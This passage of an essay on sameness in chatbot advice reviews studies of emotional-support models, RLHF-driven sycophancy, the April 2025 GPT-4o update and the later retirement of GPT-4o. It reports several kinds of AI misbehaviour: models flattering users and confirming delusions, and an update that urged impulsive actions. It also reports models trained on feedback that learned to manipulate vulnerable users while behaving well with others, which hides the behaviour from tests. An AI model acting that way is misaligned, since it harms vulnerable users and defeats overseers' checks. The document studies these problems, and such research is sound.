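Whether the flaws push people in the same direction probably depends on what users leave to the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026), a study of coding assistants, found that programmers' overall approaches stayed varied, while the details they left to the assistant converged on common defaults. Advice may work similarly. A woman who has already decided to forgive her sister, and wants help with the wording, may end up with a message much like everyone else's. If she asks whether to forgive her sister, she leaves the decision to the model too, and a tendency in its advice to many users can then affect what she does.

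For most users, the weakest premise of the monoculture argument is that nothing outside the model corrects it. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) studied a freight market in which AI agents acted for the shippers. The agents agreed extremely closely on the first day. Whether that agreement lasted depended on the market's institutions rather than on the models, because prices, capacities and ratings responded to the agents' actions.

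Emotional support from chatbots has almost no such limits. The price doesn't rise and appointments don't run out when millions of people take the same advice. Users can rate a reply, but their ratings show whether it pleased them, which is a poor guide to whether it was good for them.

The correction has to come from other people. The woman whose friend repeated a secret will probably mention it to somebody within a few days, and that person may know the friend and take a different view. Many users have someone like this. The correction fails for people who are isolated and for those who don't tell anyone about their chatbot conversations, just as most of the Belgian therapy patients didn't tell their therapists. It is also less useful if the person she confides in has asked the same model.

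### Compared with what?

Calling a set of systems a monoculture means claiming that they agree more than they should, so someone has to choose a baseline for how much they should agree. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) showed in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion.

Two models can agree more often than their overall accuracy predicts because some questions are harder than others. If each model answers 80% of questions correctly and their errors are independent, both should be right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so they should agree on whether they got it right or wrong in 68% of cases. But if half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each model gets 60% of the hard half right, that agreement rises to 76%, even though each model's overall accuracy is still 80% and their errors on the hard questions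 are independent.

Jo and colleagues applied this correction to two collections of test results, one covering 72 language models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and the other 451 models and 11,994 harder questions. Earlier methods, which accounted for each model's ability but not each question's difficulty, had shown strong excess correlation. When the researchers also accounted for difficulty, most of the excess shrank and some turned slightly negative.

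That does not prove that the models are independent, because the researchers had to infer difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions it affects will look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlations among them shrank to the level of noise, but they reappeared when more varied models were added. Monoculture is therefore hardest to detect where it is most complete. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. They advise researchers to decide beforehand, on theoretical grounds, which kinds of agreement the baseline may explain, and then to check whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable baselines.

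They concluded that some monoculture exists in the larger collection, because the models clustered by developer rather than by what they were good at. They could not tell whether it exists in the smaller one. The same doubt applies to the correlation of 0.77 between forecasting models in the previous section. Part of it may come from events that surprised everybody, although such events would also raise the correlation among human forecasters.

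In emotional support, the equivalent of a hard question is a person almost anyone would struggle to help, such as a parent whose child has just died. If three chatbots all fail that parent, they may share a flaw, or the task may be close to impossible. Comparing the chatbots only with one another cannot show which explanation is right. Comparing them with good human counsellors who have similar clients would help, but a flaw shared by counsellors and chatbots would still be mistaken for the difficulty of the task.

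Whether a shared model is harmful also depends on what would replace it. One model seems to offer less variety than a wide range of skilled counsellors. But at one in the morning the woman's alternative was lying awake alone, and even a rather uniform adviser may be better than that.

### One good adviser or many poor ones

The simplest reply to the monoculture argument is that one good adviser used by everyone may be better than many varied but poor ones. If a model gives bad advice to 5% of people and friends give it to 20%, replacing the friends with the model cuts the share of people who get bad advice by 15 percentage points, even if the model always fails the same 5%. Those people have a complaint if a friend would have advised them better, but returning everyone to friends' advice would be a poor remedy because it would fail four times as many people.

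The reply also holds when the model's average effect is uncertain, if its likely advantage is large enough. Suppose varied advisers leave average well-being unchanged, and the best guess is that the model raises it by 0.1 SD, with an uncertainty of 0.1 SD either way. The model then has about a 16% chance of leaving the population worse off. If the best guess is 0.3 SD with the same uncertainty, the chance is about one in a thousand. The case for variety is strongest when a model is only slightly better than the alternatives and nobody has measured its effects well.

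Hedden and Raghavan add that a monoculture can incorporate the varied judgments it replaces. In their simulations, firms chose among 1,000 candidates using imperfect estimates of each one's quality. Firms with separate estimates hired better people than firms that shared a single equally accurate estimate, but firms did best when they all used the average of the separate estimates. Hedden and Raghavan concede that averaging may be impractical, since someone would first have to collect every recruiter's opinion.

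Personal advice also can't always be averaged. If half of a panel of counsellors would tell the woman to call her friend and half would tell her to end the friendship, no midpoint between them is good advice. A model could describe both views and leave the choice to her, so that a single system would preserve some of the variety in the counsellors' advice.

Perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture, according to Hedden and Raghavan, is that it discourages experimentation. Suppose that writing an unsent letter helps a hurt person more than a breathing exercise does, but the first few people to try it happen to have a bad week. If everyone follows the same record of what has worked, people may never try the letter again. Separate groups with separate records would be unlikely to all give up on it. Hedden and Raghavan simulated choices of this kind between two options and found that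 society failed to identify the better one more often when everyone shared the same information. They also proved that this holds in general over a long enough period.

In hiring, scarcity limits the problem because the firms cannot all employ the favourite, so most of them have to try somebody else. But a chatbot can recommend the breathing exercise to everyone. Hedden and Raghavan note that a little randomness, or a minority who ignore the recommendation, is often enough to keep people experimenting. Chatbots' replies vary by chance, and plenty of people disregard the advice. But few people come back a month later to report whether the letter or the breathing exercise helped, so a chatbot seldom gets this feedback.

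## How alike the advice is across users and across models

Researchers can measure whether a chatbot really would recommend the same breathing exercise to everyone. But studies of AI and sameness measure four different things, and people often cite evidence for one as proof of another. In the case of the woman and her friend, the four would look like this:

- One model repeats itself, giving much the same advice to everyone who describes such a quarrel.
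- Different models agree, so she would hear much the same from ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude.
- Users' texts become alike, so the messages people send their friends after consulting a chatbot read like one another.
- Users' choices become alike, so more people decide to forgive, or to wait a week.

People's choices are part of how they cope, but the polish of their messages is not. Repetitive advice may lead people to make the same choices, but a thousand people could also send equally polished messages that say quite different things.

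### One model repeating itself

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real users and collected 50 replies to each request from each model. They compared the replies using embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed so that texts about similar things get similar lists. A similarity of 1 means the lists match, and a similarity near 0 means the texts are unrelated. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 replies to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Replies to different requests scored 0.1 to 0.2.

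Comparing the similarity of replies with a baseline near zero makes the repetition look worse than it is. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) points out that any two replies to the same request share a subject, a tone and a rough length, even when their ideas differ. The paper examined pairs of such replies with different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief. Their median similarity was already 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of pairs were above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs were above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. The models do repeat themselves, but the fair comparison for that 61% is 20–32%.

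Verdicts on quarrels are easier to compare than free text. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on 2,939 stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When a model judged the same story again, its verdict changed in only 4–13% of cases. Trivial edits, such as different weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts, while retelling the same events from a different point of view changed 24.3%.

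Chance therefore adds little variety to a model's verdicts. The way people tell their stories adds more, but that variety isn't very useful, because the facts of the quarrel were the same. Someone who describes a quarrel in the third person may get a different verdict from someone who writes "I", regardless of who behaved worse.

### Different models agreeing

In the *Artificial Hivemind* study, replies from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success and wealth. When asked for a metaphor involving time, the models mostly wrote that time is a river. Schaeffer and colleagues later used a model to label the comparison in each reply. Time was compared to a river in 90% of replies from 43 of the original models and in 80% of replies from 15 newer ones.

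However, people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and nobody knows how often they would do so if asked today. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out in a small pilot, but they suspected that most of the paid participants had used AI to write their answers.

The evidence on whether models are growing more alike varies by task. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, comparing models from different companies that came out at about the same time. On a task that asked for unusual uses for everyday objects, the average distance between models (1 minus similarity) fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the open-ended requests it fell much less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

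Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, doubted that a single embedding score could settle the matter. They asked people to rate how alike 90 pairs of replies were in meaning. The ratings had a correlation of 0.42 with embedding similarity and 0.61 with a method that matches replies sentence by sentence. The researchers then compared 18 models on 25 measures, scoring each measure as follows:

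similarity between models = (random distance − distance between models) / (random distance − distance within a model).

Random distance is the average distance between two replies picked from any request and any model. The score is 1 if two models' replies to a request are no further apart than two replies from one model, and 0 if they are as far apart as random pairs. For embeddings, the score was (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101), or 0.91. It was 0.81 for the content of individual sentences, 0.34 for one measure of shared wording, and about 0.1 for how replies open and close. The researchers write that models "say similar things in different words".

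They also followed five families of models from 2024 to 2026. Of the measures that changed significantly, 17 out of 22 showed each model becoming more repetitive, but 14 out of 21 showed the models becoming less alike. The embedding distance between models fell by 10%, which fits the trend that Patel and colleagues found, while the sentence-by-sentence distance rose by 9.6%. Models may be becoming more alike in the general meaning of their answers but not in the details.

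For someone in distress, a detail of the advice can matter more than its general meaning. If one reply says to call a friend tonight and another says to wait a week, their embeddings might still be nearly identical, because the replies would share a subject, a tone and most of their sympathy. Two replies with little wording in common might both say to wait.

To find out which ideas disappear, researchers have to sort answers by content. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, did this for climate change. They asked 29 models for the best way to deal with it, in 64 wordings and 50 times each, and sorted the solutions into 48 topics. They then compared raw models with versions trained to act as assistants to see which solutions became more or less prominent, and they report that the range narrowed. The same method would work for advice about quarrels and grief, and could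 show, for example, whether training makes a model less likely to mention prayer, an apology or a visit to a sister.

### What happens to users' texts

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), since published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, is a study of more than 880,000 texts. The researchers measured how much the complexity of writing varied between texts in Reddit stories, local news and computer science abstracts from 2018 onwards. The variation declined in all three after the release of ChatGPT. However, it was already declining in the abstracts, and the amount of AI-written text in the news articles did not predict the change, so the trends alone are weak evidence that AI was responsible.

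The experiment is more convincing. The researchers had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polish 1,000 stories and 1,000 abstracts written before ChatGPT existed. The variance in complexity usually fell. Where the fall was statistically significant, it was 21–50%, which is an 11–29% fall in standard deviation. The meaning barely changed, and 87% of the rewritten texts had a similarity above 0.95 to the originals. All three models are now old, and newer ones may change texts more or less than these did.

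Polishing also removed clues about the writer. Programs that predict a writer's age, personality or empathy from a text were less accurate on the polished versions, and they tended to overestimate age and underestimate empathy. Sourati and colleagues warn that polishing could also make signs of depression or suicidal thoughts harder to detect. If the woman has a chatbot polish her message, her friend may understand what it says but miss how hurt she is.

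### What happens to users' ideas and choices

Gordon Burtch's study of programmers, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, is one of the few to separate how people express a solution from the solution itself. Burtch analysed 61,565 programs submitted to 285 online contests between 2019 and mid-2026. Everyone in a contest works on the same problem, so differences between programs reflect differences in how people tackled it.

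Burtch described each program in two ways. One counted short runs of literal code, giving more weight to rarer ones, so it picked up habits such as how programmers name variables. The other was an embedding designed to find code that does a similar job. To check that the two measured different things, Burtch built test programs that combined five methods with five naming styles. The embedding placed programs with the same method close together even when their variable names differed, while the count of literal code grouped them by naming style.

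After ChatGPT's release, the average distance between programs in a contest, measured on literal code, fell by 0.0017 a month, or about 0.07 over three and a half years from a starting level of 0.78. The distance between their approaches did not change significantly, but that estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.0021 a month to a rise of 0.0006, so it could have fallen as fast as the distance in literal code. Contests with more AI-written comments also had slightly more similar approaches. Burtch's finding is better read as evidence that approaches converged much less than syntax, not as proof that they didn't converge.

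Contestants also have a reason to differ, because copying everyone else's method seldom wins, whereas people coping with a break-up have no such incentive to be original. Ideas also sometimes become more alike when people use AI. Patel and colleagues cite an experiment in which writers who got story ideas from an AI, and so left part of the plot to it, wrote stories that readers thought better but that were more alike than those of writers working alone.

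### Tests on emotional support

Few direct tests of this kind cover emotional support, and those described here compare replies, not what people did afterwards. The largest is about leaving a partner. In *Recognition Without Authorization*, Van Nuenen (2026) gave four models 11,565 posts from a Reddit relationship forum and compared their advice with the top-voted comment on each post. The table shows the leave ratio, which is based on words about leaving and staying. A higher ratio means the advice leans more towards leaving.

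| Adviser | All posts | 153 posts where at least 70% of comments favoured leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Top-voted comment | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.20 | 0.34 |

All four models leaned towards leaving less than the commenters did, but DeepSeek's leave ratio was twice Ministral's. The models also often disagreed about what the problem was, and all four picked the same one of 70 categories for only 17.8% of posts. In the 891 cases where all four identified some kind of harm, their average leave ratio was still only 0.39, compared with 0.64 for the commenters.

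The forum is not a neutral standard, because its voting system rewards blunt and decisive answers, and van Nuenen does not treat its advice as correct. The 153 posts in the last column were selected because commenters favoured leaving, so the human figure there is bound to be high. The models were also small and cheap, as in several of the studies above, because collecting thousands of answers from the largest models is expensive.

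The models also used the language of therapy more uniformly than commenters did. They used it for nearly every problem, while commenters used it for some and hardly at all for others. When someone asked how to split the rent with a partner who earned more, a commenter suggested dividing it in proportion to income, while a model advised the person to honour their "boundaries around financial security".

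*HEART* (2026) compared how 16 models and 12 people continued 300 conversations with someone seeking support. The researchers sorted the replies into 15 strategies, such as asking questions, naming an emotion or offering another way to see the problem. The gap between the most and least used strategy was 60 percentage points among the human replies and 71 to 80 points among the model families, because the models relied more on reassurance, acknowledgement and encouragement. The difference is clear but not enormous, and 12 people might be expected to vary more than one family of models. Human judges still preferred the models' replies to the people's, by 47% to 36%, with the rest tied. Some of the researchers work for a company whose model ranked second, though this has little bearing on the strategy counts.

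Models often put several strategies into one reply. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), a study of support for people who had suffered verbal harassment, model replies suggested an average of 5.6 strategies and human replies suggested 1.3. A longer list gives each person more to choose from, but if everyone gets the same list, the population may hear of fewer strategies than it would from many people who each suggest one.

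*ELEPHANT* (2025), a study of sycophancy, gives some evidence that the lists overlap. Advice from models was closer than human advice to four stock themes: self-care, professional help, talking openly and deep breathing. Mistral's model was closest to these themes and Gemini was furthest from them. The researchers chose the themes from the most common phrases in the advice, so if most of those phrases came from models, the choice would favour this result.

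Evidence on whether models give the same moral verdicts is mixed. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) surveyed 28 models and found that leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed especially strongly on dilemmas with no obvious answer. Companies have since replaced all of those models. Van Nuenen cites a later study of everyday quarrels that found low agreement between models.

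### Would several models help?

Spreading people across several models removes the errors that differ between the models but not those they share. Whether these four models share an error depends on which leave ratio is right. If the Reddit comments were right, all four models would err in the same direction, by an average of 0.28, and dividing users equally among them would leave the population with that same average error. If the right ratio were 0.30, two models would lean too far towards staying and two too far towards leaving, and an equal division would bring the average error close to zero. Judging whether the four models offer useful variety therefore requires some idea of what good advice would be.

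The variance formula would give the effect of having several models if r, the correlation between their tendencies, were known. The table again uses 0.1 SD as the typical effect of a single model.

| Correlation (r) | Two models | Four models | Any number of models, at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.077 | 0.063 | 0.045 |
| 0.5 | 0.087 | 0.079 | 0.071 |
| 0.77 | 0.094 | 0.091 | 0.088 |

Two models with a correlation of 0.5 have a smaller spread than any number of models with a correlation of 0.77, the figure for forecasting errors. Adding one very different model can therefore reduce the spread more than adding many similar ones. Nobody has measured this correlation for emotional support.

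A person could also ask a second model for its opinion of the first one's advice. In *HEART*, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic judged which of two supportive replies was better, and any two of them agreed about 86% of the time, compared with about 80% for two people. The models had a scoring guide and the people did not, which may account for some of the difference. Even so, a second model's approval is weaker evidence than it appears, particularly because the model judges were more likely to err by favouring warm replies that ignored the details of the conversation.

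### Different characters on one model

A company could run several deliberately different characters on the same weights, perhaps one that asks questions, one that gives blunt advice and one that mostly listens. This would cost far less than training several models, but it is hard to make the characters differ in substance.

Van Nuenen tested something similar by telling the four models to answer 500 posts as a commenter on the forum would. The gap between models and commenters narrowed by 48% on hedging and by 38% on advice to leave. But the models became even more likely to validate people's feelings instead of telling them they were free to act, which widened the gap on that measure by 77%. DeepSeek adopted the role and told one person "DUMP HER", while GPT-4.1-nano kept hedging. Telling a model to play a character can change its tone while leaving much of its disposition in place.

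Tests on creative writing suggest the same thing. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one embedding-based measure of variety more than tripled, but the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance. *Creative Priming* (2026) examined DARLING, a method of training models to give more varied answers, and found that much of the added variety was in style. The trained model wrote longer replies and used twice as many lists.

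Other changes may alter the advice more deeply. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) gives the example of a question about how a couple should deal with unequal incomes. The persona reply advised them to negotiate a shared arrangement directly, whereas the reply generated in the user's own language treated the problem as one of gradually understanding each other. Peter and colleagues found that a model trained specially for climate questions helped preserve a wider range of solutions. Training separate models for emotional support might do the same, but it would cost more than writing a few system prompts.

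### Letting users choose

Some people want a list of options and others want to be left to talk, so a choice of characters could suit both, and a person who finds one character useless could try another. But people choose what they like, and *HEART* warns that a reply can feel good to read without changing anything. If most users pick the warmest character, a company that offers four will still have most of its users on one.

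People could also choose the characters whose faults harm them most. Someone who can't bear disagreement may choose the character that never disagrees, and someone who avoids difficult conversations may choose the one that never suggests them. The average effect across the population could then be close to zero while both people get worse.

Assigning characters at random would prevent this sorting and give researchers a comparison group. If people with the questioning character were more likely to have made up with their friends a month later, the company would have learned something it couldn't learn from satisfaction ratings. But random assignment takes away users' choice, and they would have good reason to object if the company suspected from the start that one character was worse.

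### When some of the variants are worse

Offering a variety of characters doesn't lower the expected benefit when a company has no idea which one is best, but usually it will have some idea. Suppose its main character is like the model in the earlier example, with an expected benefit of 0.1 SD, give or take 0.1, and a 16% chance of leaving the population worse off. The company then adds three characters with the same uncertainty and divides its users equally among the four. The correlation between any two characters' effects is 0.5.

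If the three new characters are nearly as good, with an expected benefit of 0.072 SD each, the chance of harming the population on average stays at 16%. If they are better than that, the variety lowers this risk. But if the company expects only 0.04 SD from each, the average expected benefit falls by almost half, to 0.055 SD, and the risk that the company wanted to reduce rises to about 24%.

More characters also need more testing. A company that divides a fixed testing budget among four characters will know less about each one, and may miss a fault it would have found in a single model. The fault would reach only a quarter of the users, but it would harm each of them just as much.

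## Where a model's shared tendencies come from and what an update does

A model can learn to flatter people without anyone at the company wanting it to. Companies train their models partly on people's ratings of replies, and people tend to rate agreeable replies highly, so the model becomes more agreeable. Every user then gets the more agreeable model, because they all use the same weights.

### How approval becomes agreement

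OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT. OpenAI starts with a base model, which has learned to continue text, and trains it on examples of good replies. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, software scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. The score, called the reward, combines several signals, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

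People can't score every reply by hand, so companies often train a second model, a reward model, on a large set of human choices between two replies. It gives each reply a number. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, links these numbers to people's choices:

chance that people prefer reply A to reply B = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B)).

If the rewards are equal, the chance is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 0.405, it is 60%.

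*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this formula to show how a slight preference among raters can grow during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Suppose the woman from the first section believes that her friend repeated the secret out of spite, when in fact it slipped out. The model can either agree with her or suggest that it may have been an accident. Before RLHF, the model agrees 30% of the time. Raters prefer the agreeing reply 60% of the time, so its reward is 0.405 higher than the other reply's.

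Training multiplies the odds of the agreeing reply by e^(β × 0.405), where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards.

| Training pressure (β) | How often the model agrees |
|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 30% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 3 | 59% |
| 5 | 76% |

Raters chose the more pleasant of two replies and leaned only slightly towards agreement. Their choices produced a model that agrees with the user about three times in four, though none of them asked for that. Training can only amplify what the model already does, so if the model had initially agreed once in a thousand times, the same training would have left it agreeing less than once in a hundred.

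Raters who dislike gross flattery may still fail to prevent the milder kind. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing replies are mildly flattering and win 60% of comparisons against a reply that doesn't agree, while the tenth is so fawning that it loses 99%. The average reward is then slightly lower for agreeing than for not agreeing. But at β = 1, training mostly removes the fawning replies and makes the mild ones more common, so the model agrees 37% of the time, up from 30%.

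Shapira and colleagues also tested publicly released reward models. For factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers generated many replies and kept the one with the highest reward, the selected replies were more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the others. A reward model can therefore reduce sycophancy where raters recognise and value the correct answer. A rater who has read only one side of a quarrel has no correct answer to check against, so the bias towards agreement may be stronger there, but this experiment did not cover quarrels.

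### Why more raters would not solve it

Hiring more raters averages out their individual quirks but not a preference they share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes a similar point about raters who work under the same conditions. Companies often check rating quality by measuring how much raters agree, which would not detect a shared bias.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, because people favour replies that match their own beliefs. They have not tested this. If they are right, a chatbot's thumbs-up button is a particularly risky source of ratings, since the person who presses it is always the user who wrote the prompt.

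The rating also comes too early, because the woman would rate the reply she got at one in the morning, before she had spoken to her friend. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) point out that companies train models to win approval in brief exchanges, although people use them for months. This may also explain why models have learned relationship-seeking behavior.

Good average ratings can hide a fault that affects few people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of them were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. A company that tested such a model on typical users would miss the manipulation.

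### What Claude's conversations show

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make moral judgments that were not really their own, or act against their values. They call this risk "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what the person went on to believe or do.

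| Kind of distortion | What could happen | Most common form |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | The user comes to believe something false | Claude confirms what the user already suspects |
| Value judgment | The user leaves a moral judgment to Claude | Claude passes a verdict on someone's character |
| Action | The user leaves a personal decision or message to Claude | Claude writes the complete message |

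Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion, such as confirming a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion.

About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least one of the three distortions at a moderate or severe level, compared with about 5% on health and wellness and under 1% on software development. The 8% is not comparable with the 0.076% because it includes moderate cases and all three distortions. In a moderate case, someone might regularly ask Claude to decide what is right or wrong.

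In the more serious conversations about relationships, people asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner loved them. Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and advised users to block or leave them, though it had heard only one side. Others asked for messages to send to someone they were dating, and Claude gave them the exact wording, the emojis and the number of hours to wait. In most conversations with reality distortion, the distortion grew over time because each confirmation gave the user something to build on. Moral verdicts and scripts more often stayed at the same level.

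Some transcripts contained signs that the distortion had taken effect. In 0.048% of conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018%, the user had acted in a way that conflicted with their own values. Some people sent messages that Claude had written, then came back and said "it wasn't me". The true figures are probably higher, since few people who regret a message return to tell the chatbot.

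### What users approved of

To see whether users liked such conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 others that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average where users had acted against their values, often with regret, but it stayed above average where users had adopted a false belief. Users can't mark down an error that they still believe, so a company that trained on these ratings would reward its model for some of these errors.

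Companies don't have to use the ratings in this raw form. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit distorting replies from Claude, generated 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to select the best. The share of distorting replies did not change much.

Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly from about June 2025, soon after Anthropic released the Claude 4 models. But the rise was gradual, and it could also have come from users confiding more or from more vulnerable people giving ratings. The researchers do not attribute it to any one cause.

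The study is observational, so it can't separate Claude's tendencies from what users brought to it. Someone who already believes that a neighbour is spying on them will have a stranger conversation with any adviser. The study also had no human comparison, and a loyal friend who hears one side of a break-up may also call the ex a narcissist. Sharma and colleagues saw each conversation separately, so they could not follow anyone over time. People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't.

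The classification was also approximate. Claude Opus 4.5 sorted the conversations into four levels from none to severe, and over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. This test is lenient because rating a moderate case as severe would still count as agreement. The percentages are a rough guide to how often the problem occurs on Claude, and Sharma and colleagues expect other companies' models to differ.

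### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement on the case, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

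Three kinds of checks could have stopped the release. The model did well in automated tests, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, a small number of users got the new model and seemed to like it. Experienced staff also tried the model, and some said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it because of the favourable numbers, despite the staff's impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

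An A/B test is a kind of randomised trial, and a good one can detect small effects. But OpenAI judged this test by signals such as thumbs-up ratings, which it had also trained the model to increase. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model will do well on such a test because it flatters them. Testing the model on more users would not have corrected this bias and would have made the misleading result look more certain.

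OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the update was clearly causing problems, and that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update was a common shock, since ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time and the new behaviour spread to the GPT-4o service within two days. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance, so users whose chatbot suddenly began praising all their plans had no particular reason to suspect an update. OpenAI did not estimate in either of its accounts how many people took the model's advice or came to harm.

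OpenAI also admitted that it had not made personal advice a primary focus, although many people had begun to use ChatGPT for it. The company wrote that it had a responsibility to adjust, with so many people "depending on a single system for guidance". This is the problem of correlated influence, though OpenAI did not discuss whether several different systems would be safer.

People noticed the fault partly because it appeared suddenly. They could compare Friday's ChatGPT with Wednesday's, and they posted many examples on social media of bad ideas it had praised. Far fewer people would have noticed the same change if it had taken a year. One Useful Thing's *Personality and Persuasion* says that GPT-4o had already been growing more sycophantic and that the update sped this up. Restoring the previous version therefore also restored whatever sycophancy it already had.

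### Losing a familiar personality

An update can also hurt people by removing behaviour they value. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study of 54,861 Reddit posts led by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School. The posts came from the 30 days before and after two updates. In February 2023, the companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which users found colder than its predecessor.

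The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Users on both forums wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts that expressed this loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "suicide".

These are percentages of posts, and an unpopular update gives unhappy people a reason to post. The study did not include clinical assessments, and De Freitas expects Reddit users to react more strongly than the average person. The increase in distress among all users could therefore be much smaller. Still, given the timing, the updates probably caused the change in what people wrote.

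OpenAI removed GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, and restored it within days after protests under the hashtag #keep4o. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts from 6–14 August 2025. In about 27% of the posts, users expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and in 13% they said they depended on it for work or other tasks. One user, who called the chatbot Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," and another wished for a chance to say goodbye.

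Many of the protesters objected to losing the choice. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to refer to users' rights (27.7% compared with 14.9%), but Lai found no clear difference in how often they expressed grief. The 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are better evidence of what the protesters felt than of how many people felt it.

The reaction extended beyond English speakers. *The GPT-4o Shock*, a 2025 comparison of Japanese and English comments on the switch, quotes a Japanese user who described the old model as "like a friend of my heart".

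OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. With several hundred million users, that is still several hundred thousand people. The share was higher among people who could choose the model, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers 61,846 #keep4o posts in 38 languages, written from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting spiked when OpenAI first removed GPT-4o and was highest around its final retirement, despite the advance notice. Wu used a language model to sort the posts by content. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement.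 Only 2.3% of all the posts that Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives, such as moving to another model.

A common shock can give the people it affects some power that they would lack individually. A retiring counsellor's clients, perhaps a hundred people, mostly don't know one another and can do little about the loss. GPT-4o's users all lost it at the same time and could find one another under a hashtag, which helped them get it back in August. If its advice had only become slightly worse, they would have had nothing to organise around.

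### When one repair undoes another

Users who missed GPT-4o called its successors "cold", "robotic" and "soulless". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested the claim that the newer models had lost empathy and rejected it. It also cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. Such attachment could make a faulty model harder to replace.

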